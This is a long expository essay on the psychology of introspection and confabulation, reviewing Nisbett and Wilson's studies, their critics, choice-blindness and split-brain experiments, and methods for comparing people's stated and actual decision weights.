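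### Stockings, detergent, a lecturer and two cords

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers habitually look at everything before they choose, which favours whatever they see last.

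In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the rate of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

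When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that these reports came from insight. For each expected answer, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so for at least one answer, more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

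In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which people seemed to reverse cause and effect. They showed 118 students an interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer. Half saw him being friendly and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him play a cold teacher who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust his students to do the reading. On an 8-point scale of liking, he averaged 5.48 when he was warm and 3.18 when he was cold. Most students who saw him being warm found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw him being cold found them irritating.

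Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so he had not just smiled more when he was being nice. Students who saw the cold version with sound also disliked his accent more, but a silent tape can't show whether he had kept his accent the same.

The researchers asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said, on balance, that all three had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students may have been partly right, if his looks and accent really were unattractive. But in that case, the students who had seen the warm version were wrong to report, on average, no such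 effect.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Each time someone found a solution, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord moving. The person typically thought of the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

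Maier then asked the participants how they had come up with the idea. One answered, "It just dawned on me." A professor of psychology said that he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

Another of Maier's hints, twirling a weight on a cord, didn't help anyone solve the problem. Some people saw it before the useful hint, and all of them said the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, because a weight on a cord looks much more like the solution than a cord somebody has brushed against. The result also casts doubt on the reports of people who correctly named the moving cord, since they may have chosen it only because they had seen nothing more plausible.

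People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how much the extract moved students, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact. In a study of a documentary film, the noise of a power saw outside the room had no detectable effect on people's ratings, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. People were more accurate when the picture was out of focus, which also had no detectable effect, as only 27% thought it had affected their ratings.

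Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They say they were bad at finding them, since most of the things they expected to influence people didn't, and many that they expected to have no influence did. Still, a handful of situations chosen this way can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Some of the shoppers may also have suspected that position mattered but denied it to avoid looking foolish.

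### Comparing people with outsiders

If people explain themselves from shared beliefs, an outsider who has only read a description of the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also told some readers that they would meet her and others that they would meet a different applicant.

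Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how these features had influenced each rating. The outsiders, who read no file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence how much they liked her.

The researchers calculated the actual effect of a feature by taking the average rating from readers whose file included it and subtracting the average from readers whose file did not. They then compared the readers' reports with the outsiders' predictions and with the actual effects. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

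| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everybody knows that a good academic record ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the truth, and the outsiders did no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the spilled coffee, which greatly influenced how flexible the applicant seemed to readers, without their knowing it.

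Nisbett and Wilson thought it very unlikely that the two groups reached such similar answers by different means. They proposed that a correct report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

Similar answers are good evidence that the readers and outsiders shared beliefs, but they don't show that the readers relied only on those beliefs. Someone in Oslo who says on a January morning that it is cold outside may have looked at a thermometer, even though a person in Madrid would have guessed the same. Similarly, the man whom the stranger hit may remember his anger rising as the blow landed, even though anyone could have guessed his reason. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the comparison with outsiders is therefore confounded. They also think that Nisbett and Wilson chose their evidence selectively, and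 that people in the experiments may have been responding to hints about what the researchers expected.

Averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant less and the other half like the applicant more, by equal amounts, and each reader knew how it had affected her. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. An outsider who thought the spill made no difference would match the readers' average report exactly, without knowing how it had affected any of them.

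Each correlation also compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each feature. Two unrelated sets of five numbers would show a correlation at least as strong as .77 about one time in eight. The agreement on all four judgements is harder to explain by chance.

### Causes that only the experimenter can see

Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), reanalysed the data from the job application experiment, this time comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports. MacCoun's master's thesis on the dispute, *In Search of Introspection* (1983), summarises the results. Readers who said that a feature had influenced them tended to have given higher ratings than average. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence that people have some access to what influences them.

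They also objected to what Nisbett and Wilson count as a cause. The experimenter discovers that position matters by comparing many people's choices. If position had not mattered, about 13 of the 52 passers-by would still have picked the right-hand stockings, and no one can tell them from the people who picked that pair because of its position. The word pairs raise the same problem. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20% with it, about half of the students who say it with the cue would have said it anyway. A student who explains that his mother uses Tide could well be one of them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that something else may have mattered more to the person.

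Someone who sees only one version of a situation can't compare versions as the experimenter does. *Self-reports on mental processes* (Nihm, 1984) describes how a researcher could use this to make people seem to lack self-insight. The researcher deceives them, shows each person one version, and asks them what was varied between versions. They will fail to identify it, and the researcher can then claim that they don't understand the causes of their own behaviour.

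Nihm's recipe explains why no shopper volunteered that position had mattered, but not why nearly all of them denied it when the interviewer asked. A shopper who couldn't tell whether it had mattered might have said "I suppose it could have". Their confidence suggests that they were relying on a belief about what makes people prefer one pair of stockings to another, and that position was not part of that belief.

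One way round the problem is to have each person judge many cases, so that the experimenter can work out what influenced that person in particular. MacCoun reports that Nisbett and Lee Ross objected that people can then notice a pattern in their own answers, just as an outsider could. They also argued that "life itself has a between design", meaning that we meet a warm lecturer or a cold one, but never the same man in both versions. That is true of the driver, who can't repeat her Saturday with a different junction. It is less true of a regular coffee drinker, who has hundreds of afternoons to compare, though she probably hasn't kept records of them.

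### Studies in which people did better than outsiders

Peter White used the many-cases method in 1980. People rated how much they would like 32 fictitious individuals, then said, either immediately or a week later, what had influenced their ratings. White reasoned that their memory of how they had reached their judgements would fade in a week but their general beliefs would not. MacCoun reports that those who answered immediately were significantly more accurate on three of five traits. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) describes a reanalysis of White's data that found no evidence that memory had improved accuracy. A new version of the experiment with 51 undergraduates didn't support White either.

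Wright and Rip (1981) compared people with outsiders directly. They had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Afterwards, each person rated how desirable various features of the colleges had been in their own ranking, and guessed the other two family members' ratings. MacCoun reports that people were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them, and that their own reports accounted for 40% more of the variation.

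Those outsiders were hard to beat, since they had lived with the student for years. But a student could be more accurate than her parents without having observed how she ranked the colleges, because she may have known beforehand that she wanted to be far from home. Nisbett and Wilson allow for this kind of private knowledge, although they think people rarely react to things in ways that only they know about. In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some people to rely heavily on features that people usually ignore. Those people tended to report their influences less accurately, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

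In an experiment by Kraut and Lewis (1982), people knew in advance that they would have to say what had influenced their judgements. Their reports correlated .42 with the actual influences, and .15 after the researchers controlled for what naive outsiders would have expected. The remaining correlation was reliable, so the participants knew something that the outsiders didn't, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the outsiders' expectations left unexplained.

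Other results favoured Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences on it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's views of what had affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed, but were almost identical to the views of outsiders. MacCoun attributes this to the long delay, following Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's theory that people report best on what is still in short-term memory.

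MacCoun's own experiment had 146 students and used descriptions of 32 people. Some students thought aloud as they rated the people described, some paid special attention to how they were judging, and others had no special instructions. MacCoun gave the outsiders more information than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. They saw the same descriptions and the actual ratings, so they could look for the same patterns as the person who had made the ratings. People were significantly accurate about what had influenced them, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions.

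Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, found that people can be very accurate without introspecting. They repeated part of the job application experiment with 96 business students, varying the academic record, the spilled coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. All the students then rated her and said what had influenced them.

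Among the students who had formed an impression of the applicant, reports were almost unrelated to the actual influences (r = .25, not significant). Among those who had memorised her file, reports matched the influences nearly perfectly (r = .97). The two groups gave very similar reports (r = .85) but had judged the applicant differently. The memorisers thought the accident had made her more sensitive to other people's problems, as common sense would suggest, while the students who had formed an impression tended to hold it against her.

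Beauvois and Cambon infer that the memorisers had formed no opinion as they read, so they worked one out at the end from their beliefs about what such facts imply. They used the same beliefs to report what had influenced them, so their reports were accurate because their judgements had followed those beliefs, not because they had observed how they were judging. The correlations compare only 12 pairs of averages, but the result counts against treating accuracy alone as a sign of introspection.

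Johansson, who studies how people defend choices that an experimenter has secretly switched, writes in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the empirical debate "soon came to a standstill". Together, the studies make it unlikely that people's explanations come only from shared beliefs. They don't show that people also observe the process that produced their behaviour, since knowing their own tastes would be enough to give them an advantage over outsiders.

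### What Nisbett and Wilson allow people to know

Nisbett and Wilson deny only that people have direct access to their mental *processes*. They accept that people know a great deal about the *contents* of their minds, including their sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know their own emotions and plans better than anyone else does. People can also know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. The thesis therefore gives a reason to doubt the driver's explanation of the left turn, but not her statement that she is going to the shops.

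The line between contents and processes is hard to draw. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he knew exactly how. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that this was only an intermediate result, and that he still couldn't say how his uncle's name had come to him. White objected that any process can be broken down into smaller ones. If so, a critic can always call the reported step a content and ask for the process that produced it. Smith and Miller feared that researchers would call a report "content" whenever it was right and "process" whenever it was wrong, so that no result could count against the thesis.

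Nisbett and Ross later avoided the distinction by asking whether a person is aware that particular responses depend on particular stimuli, however many steps lie between them. Experimenters can test that, but it is no longer clearly a question about introspection. Titchener had already denied that introspection reveals causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stocking study, arguing that researchers have mistaken the causes of a decision for the decision process, which a person could be expected to introspect.

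A shopper might have felt each pair in turn, found the last one slightly smoother, and settled on it. "It felt smoother" would then accurately describe how she decided, even if the pair felt smoother only because she came to it last. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the shoppers decided this way. They could have picked a pair first and thought about its quality when the interviewer asked why. Nisbett and Wilson's results can't distinguish these possibilities, but they do show that an accurate account of deciding could leave out something that changed the decision.

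### General belief and personal history

A coffee drinker who mistakenly explains her habit by saying "I'm tired" may be making either kind of mistake. If she is naming the original context, she has to remember the months when she needed coffee to stay awake. If she is relying on a general belief about why people drink coffee, she needs no such memory and could have started drinking it last week.

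Comparing a person's explanation with outsiders' guesses can help to separate the two mistakes. A stranger who reads that a woman gets a coffee at three every afternoon will probably guess that she is tired. If she gives a mistaken explanation that few strangers would guess, it more likely comes from her own past.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave people little opportunity to name an original context, because hardly anyone had a history with the situation. For example, nobody had learned years earlier to dislike the Belgian lecturer's accent. The shoppers choosing stockings may be an exception. If they picked the last pair out of a habit of looking at everything first, the habit's original purpose was to avoid missing something better. None of them said anything like "I always look at them all before I choose", but the interviewer had asked which pair was the best quality, so that would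 have been an odd reply.

Time may affect the two mistakes differently. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes after the event, because people forget the details and fill the gaps with general beliefs. A woman who no longer remembers how she came to drink coffee could name her original purpose only by luck. People's explanations of very old habits might therefore be more like those a stranger would give than their explanations of newer ones.

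People can also explain their behaviour by combining personal history with a general belief. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that the researchers said would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. They accepted four times as much current as people who could blame those symptoms only on the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. Asked why he had taken so much, a typical participant said that he didn't really know, but that he used to build radios when he was 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. His explanation applied the common belief that people get used to things to a part of his past that an outsider wouldn't have known about.

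## Confabulated reasons

The man who wondered whether building radios as a boy had got him used to electric shocks may have been confabulating. Neurologists first used the word for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with things that never happened and believe what they say. Psychologists and philosophers now also use it for healthy people who sincerely give a false or ungrounded explanation of themselves without knowing that it is one.

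An explanation can be a confabulation even if it is true. Suppose a man snaps at his daughter and says he must be hungry. He says this whenever he is short with someone, and today hunger did make him snap. But he would have said the same if a call from his bank had upset him, so he is right by luck. A grounded explanation has to be based on something that bears on why he snapped this time.

A false explanation may still be reasonable. A woman who is unusually talkative at a party attributes it to two glasses of wine. Wine generally has that effect on her, but her host has been pouring alcohol-free wine. The definition counts her explanation as a confabulation because it is false, which seems too harsh. She reasoned well from good evidence, as a doctor may when he makes an honest misdiagnosis. It is better to call a false explanation a confabulation only if it is also badly grounded. Confabulation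 is then harder to prove, because showing that someone is wrong about herself is not enough.

An explanation can also become true of later behaviour because the speaker acts on it. A man buys a bicycle because it caught his eye by the shop door, but tells his wife that he bought it to get fit. He then feels obliged to ride it to work, and by the summer he is riding to get fit. He still confabulated, because that was not why he bought it. The philosophers Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin have argued that explaining oneself often shapes later behaviour. This complicates the idea that what the driver does next is the best evidence of where she was going. If she has already given an answer, she may act consistently with it because she gave it.

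### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

The best-known confabulation comes from a teenager known as P.S., whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested in the 1970s. To control his epilepsy, surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left half. The researchers could therefore show a picture to only one half of his brain by flashing it to one side.

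Researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of the brain of P.S., a split-brain patient, and a snowy scene to the right half. P.S. then pointed to the pictures that went best with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When the researchers asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

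He correctly explained why he had chosen the chicken, but his left hand had apparently chosen the shovel because of the snow, which the left, speaking half of his brain had not seen. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", which uses whatever information it has to make sense of what the person does.

The case is persuasive because the researchers had good reason to think they knew why each hand had moved, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their shoppers had been influenced by position. P.S. could also have said that he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel.

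It is less clear how far the case generalises. P.S. had a history of severe epilepsy and was unusual even among split-brain patients, because the right half of his brain understood a good deal of language and could spell out answers with his left hand. Later work has also raised doubts about whether the two halves are completely isolated from each other. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared on either side of the visual field, but could not compare pictures across the two sides.

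The larger difficulty is that most people's brains are intact. The case of P.S. shows what someone may say when the part of his brain that speaks has no information about the cause of his act. To apply this to a coffee drinker or a driver, we would need to know that she lacks that information too, and we can't learn from this case how often people lack it.

### Defending the wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to look for confabulation in healthy people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter instead slid across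 a hidden copy of the face the participant had rejected.

People noticed the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every switch they identified in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people with two or five seconds, but making the two faces less alike made no reliable difference. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. When they described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

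Participants also gave reasons for three choices where the experimenter hadn't switched the photographs. Raters compared these with the reasons given after a switch, without knowing which were which. The reasons given after a switch were just as detailed, emotional and confident, and about as long. People were also no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say. The only difference was that they questioned their choice more often after a switch, though in only 5% of those reports.

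Some of the reasons were based on features that only the switched face had, so they could not explain the original choice. Others fitted only the original face. One person, holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn, said she had chosen her because the woman was smiling. A few people evidently remembered what had attracted them but not which face it belonged to.

Johansson and colleagues consider a radical reading of these results. If people explain choices they never made just as they explain their real ones, they may make up the reasons for their real choices too. This would fit Peter Carruthers's theory, described in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), that people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others.

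A true reason and a false one can be equally long, detailed and confident, so their similarity is weak evidence about where the true ones come from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a paper about descriptions of language models' internal states, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the experimenters could expose the false reports only because they had a separate record of each choice. The experimenters had no such record of anyone's reasons, so when they returned the right photograph and the participant praised its earrings, nobody could tell whether the earrings had attracted the participant when choosing.

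The timing is also a problem, because people gave their reasons after the switch. A woman who says "I like her earrings" may have forgotten which face she chose and trusted the photograph in her hand. Her belief about which face she chose would then be a reasonable mistake, since photographs aren't normally swapped as they are handed over, and only her claim about why she chose it might be confabulation.

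Alternatively, she may have looked at the new photograph and formed a fresh judgement. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett defend a version of this view, in which her choice has changed without her realising it. She may then be right that she prefers this face and likes the earrings, but wrong that the earrings explain the choice she made a few seconds earlier. Neither possibility implies that she did not know her reasons when she pointed.

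When the experimenter asks the woman with the photograph about her choice, she makes a fresh judgement of what is in front of her and misses the situation in which she chose. This is almost the reverse of reporting an original purpose. It is closer to Titchener's stimulus error, because she describes an object instead of her choice.

### Noticing the switch and not mentioning it

Some people may have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested the possibility with 64 people, who made their choices on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. The researchers switched 8 of 30 choices. Afterwards they explained what they had done and asked people to pick out the switched pairs.

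In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs of scenes and objects. They mentioned 56% of the switches at the time but picked out 84% afterwards. Their pupils widened more after a switch than after an ordinary trial, even when they didn't mention the switch. Of the ten people who never mentioned a switch, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply come up with reasons for the picture on the screen.

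Those eight people knew they hadn't chosen the pictures they were defending, so they were not confabulating about their choices. But an experimenter who had only their explanations would have counted them as choice-blind.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment, 23 people mentioned 60% of the switched faces at the time. They later picked out only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, along with quite a few unswitched pairs. Their pupils still widened after switches they never reported, but this could reflect a vague sense that something was odd. People are also probably more willing to blame a computer for an error than to accuse a person of a card trick, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* acknowledges that its results may not fully carry over to such tricks. If many of the people in the original study had secretly noticed, it would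 be strange for so many of them to say they *would* have noticed.

Choice blindness also depends on how well people know the options and how much they care. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate spotted about 85% of the switches. In another, adults filled in a questionnaire about their own misbehaviour, such as cheating in exams, and noticed almost every answer the researchers had altered. A driver would presumably object if her passenger told her she had set out for the dentist, but she might be easier to mislead about why she chose one bakery over another.

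### Asking how instead of why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, thought that people miss the switch because nobody helps them remember their choice. They repeated the card trick with 30 people and again switched three photographs for each person. After two of the switches, they asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the person for 17 to 45 minutes before letting her turn it over.

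The interviewer first asked her to return in her mind to the moment she saw the two faces, and to hear his question again. He then asked what she had looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew she had decided. He never asked why she chose the face, because he didn't want her to justify herself, and he avoided suggesting what she might have seen.

People detected 80% of the switches that followed an interview (20 of 25) and 33% of the others (16 of 48), even though the interview gave them much longer to forget the face. The difference is smaller if we count only the switches people noticed as soon as they saw the wrong photograph (8 of 25 with an interview and 5 of 48 without). The other 12 detections after an interview came at the end of the session, around the time the researchers revealed the trick or later.

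The interviews also produced much richer accounts, averaging about 2,900 words compared with 208. Some people said they had compared the faces feature by feature, as in a spot-the-difference puzzle, or laid one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper. Others had imagined meeting each woman and noticed how they felt about her. One had wondered how a woman would react if he said hello.

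Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people who don't get this help just comment on the photograph in front of them. Their results support the idea that people can often still recall the original face with effort. They go further and infer that people's accounts of *how* they chose are also reliable, because people drew on accurate memories to give them.

Detecting more switches doesn't show that people can describe how they chose. A man who has spent half an hour picturing a face should be better at recognising that the photograph shows somebody else, even if he invented the tracing paper in his account of choosing. A useful comparison group would repeatedly picture the two faces for as long but answer no questions about choosing. If this group detected as many switches, the detections would not be evidence that people can describe how they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues mention another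 good test, recording people's eye movements to check whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand face first really did.

The interviewer also knew which photographs he had switched. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by arguing that using two people would have changed the trick, and that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. But an interviewer who knows that a trial includes a switch might press a little harder for details without giving hints.

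### A record of the choice in the brain

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure how firmly people had made a choice before being misled about it. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral, one on top of the other, and freely decided which to concentrate on. The two images faded in and out at opposite times, so a computer could work out from the electrical activity of their brains which one they were probably attending to. The computer then showed them the image they had supposedly chosen, but on a quarter of trials it deliberately showed the other one. They then reported which image they had been attending to and how sure they were.

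Participants' reports agreed with the computer's reading of their brain activity 71% of the time after truthful feedback and 57% after false feedback. In a smaller group who also did trials without feedback, agreement on those trials fell in between. False feedback had the most influence when the brain signal favouring one image was weak and unsteady. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal and external evidence, and rely more on external evidence when internal evidence is weak.

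They also report that people were more confident when the false feedback had misled them. Of the confident reports after false feedback, 46% were correct, compared with 66% of the unconfident ones. The computer's mistakes could account for at least some of this difference, since in training it identified the right image only about 78% of the time. Suppose a woman attends to the face and the computer misidentifies her choice as the spiral. If it then gives false feedback, it shows her the face. She confidently reports the face, and the researchers record a confident confabulation although she has told the truth.

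Rebouillat and colleagues discuss such errors by the computer and ran several checks. For example, their results held when they left out trials on which people might have changed their minds at the last moment. But no check could identify every error on trials where people chose freely. The effect of feedback on what people reported is more secure, because the computer should have made mistakes about equally often whichever picture it then showed.

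Participants reported only which image they had chosen, so the experiment can't show how people come up with reasons. But it suggests why someone might accept the wrong photograph in the card trick. If she hardly preferred one face to the other, the photograph in her hand may be better evidence of her choice than her memory.

### Whether confabulating does any good

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can have benefits, including benefits for knowledge. One of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, says that she chose the right-hand stockings because they were better made. Bortolotti accepts that the shopper's explanation is badly grounded and may lead her into further mistakes, such as buying that brand again for its quality. But it also lets her go on seeing herself as someone who chooses for reasons, which may give her the confidence to keep making decisions and thinking about them.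 It also gives other people something to discuss. A friend can ask what makes stockings well made, and the shopper may learn something about stockings from the conversation, even if she doesn't learn about herself.

Bortolotti calls a belief or explanation "epistemically innocent" if it is defective in this way but brings a significant benefit for knowledge that the person could not easily have got otherwise. Only the researchers know that position matters, so the shopper has no access to the true explanation and is not giving up a better explanation for a worse one.

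A critic can reply that she could have said "I don't know, I just liked them." That is true, though her friend could still ask what she liked about them. Bortolotti could answer that people who regularly said this would come to feel less in charge of their choices and would have less to talk about. That may be right, but experiments on split brains and switched photographs don't test it, because they record what people say in the next few seconds and the prediction is about effects over months or years.

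It is also doubtful that the benefits come from confabulation itself. Most come from offering a reason that other people can question, and a well-grounded reason would serve at least as well. If so, the benefits should be credited to our habit of explaining ourselves, which is useful mainly because our explanations are often right.

A false explanation can also stop someone from looking for the true one. A coffee drinker may be sure that she gets coffee every afternoon because she is tired, when the real reason is that she passes the kitchen on her way back from a meeting. She may go to bed earlier for a month and still get the coffee. If she had admitted that she didn't know the reason, she might have tried another route.

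## How accurately people can report what they weighed

Mazar and Wood's coffee drinkers were right that tiredness affected them but wrong about how much. Most acts have several causes, so a person can name them all and still misjudge which mattered most. To measure this kind of mistake, a researcher needs one number for how much each influence affected the person's choices and another for how much the person says it did.

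### Actual weights and stated weights

Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about rent, distance from work and size. A researcher shows her many pairs of flats and asks which of each pair she would take. He scores every flat on each feature from 0, for the worst on offer, to 1, for the best, so a cheap flat gets a high score for rent. To compare flat A with flat B, he subtracts B's score from A's on each feature, multiplies the difference by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

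*D* = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + *w*₃(*a*₃ − *b*₃)

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two flats' scores for rent, and the other pairs are their scores for distance and size. The chance that she chooses A rises with *D*:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*cD*))

The constant *c* represents how consistently she follows her weights. If either *D* or *c* is 0, she is equally likely to choose either flat. If *c* is large, she is almost certain to choose the flat with the advantage, even when that advantage is small.

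The researcher can't see her actual weights, so he estimates them from her choices. He tries a set of weights, calculates how probable they make each choice she made, and multiplies these probabilities. Then he adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible. This procedure is a form of logistic regression. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) call it standard practice in *Self-Interpretability*, a paper that applies the same measure to language models. Doubling all the weights and halving *c* would leave every probability the same, so her choices reveal only the proportions between the weights, and the researcher can scale them to add up to 1. To get her stated weights, he can ask her to divide 100 points between the features.

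Say her actual weights are 0.6 for rent, 0.3 for distance and 0.1 for size, and her stated weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation between the two sets is about .80, which sounds impressive. But she has understated the main influence on her choices by a third, and she thinks distance mattered just as much. For some pairs of flats, her stated weights would even predict the wrong choice:

| Feature | Flat A | Flat B | Difference | Difference × actual weight | Difference × stated weight |
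|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Distance | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (*D*) | | | | 0.06 | −0.08 |

If *c* is 10, she has a 65% chance of choosing flat A, but someone relying on her stated weights would estimate 31%.

The correlation does not show this because it measures only whether the two sets of weights rise and fall together. If she had stated weights of 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275, the correlation would have been 1, but she would still have understated rent by a third. With only three features, two unrelated sets of weights would also correlate at .80 or more about one time in five. A study should therefore use more features and report the size of the errors as well as the correlation. The flat hunter's stated weights are off by 0.13 on average.

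The actual weight of a factor also depends on the options available. If all the flats a renter is comparing cost within £20 a month of each other, rent will hardly affect her choices, even if she would refuse to pay £300 more for any of them. She might still say she gave rent a high weight because it usually matters to her. Her report would then overstate how much rent affected these choices, though it would accurately describe what she wants from a flat.

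### Brokers and doctors

Psychologists were making such comparisons by the early 1970s, mostly with people who judge things for a living. The researcher asks a judge to rate many cases and estimates the actual weights from the ratings. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews this work, which at first seemed to show that experts have little idea how they reach their judgements. Among 13 stockbrokers who assessed shares, actual and stated weights correlated only .34. The brokers had eight pieces of information about each share, and each piece was the most important according to at least one broker. Judges tended to overstate their minor influences and understate their major ones, as the flat hunter did.

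Newell and Shanks think the method partly explains why stated weights differ from actual ones. The actual weights are estimated from a long series of judgements, while the judge usually states her weights only once at the end, so the stated weights are bound to be less reliable. She may also misunderstand the question. If a researcher asks a doctor how important cholesterol was, meaning how much it influenced her prescriptions, she may say how important it is for heart disease. This is close to Titchener's stimulus error, because she describes the patients' illness instead of her own judgement.

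Another problem is that the made-up cases vary two features independently to separate their influence, but in real patients features such as high blood pressure and excess weight tend to go together. A doctor may be used to relying on whichever she notices first. If she keeps switching between them in the experiment, each will have a moderate actual weight, though she may truthfully say that she considers both very important.

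People can recognise their own weights more easily than they can state them. Harries and colleagues asked family doctors whether they would prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower cholesterol, to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of actual weights, one of which was the doctor's own, and asked for the three that looked most like his or hers. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, when guessing would have included it 25% of the time.

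After ten months, the doctors are unlikely to have remembered how they had decided about particular patients. More likely, they knew their general prescribing habits, for example that they prescribed more readily to smokers than their colleagues did. That is real self-knowledge, but a colleague who had worked with them for years might have it too.

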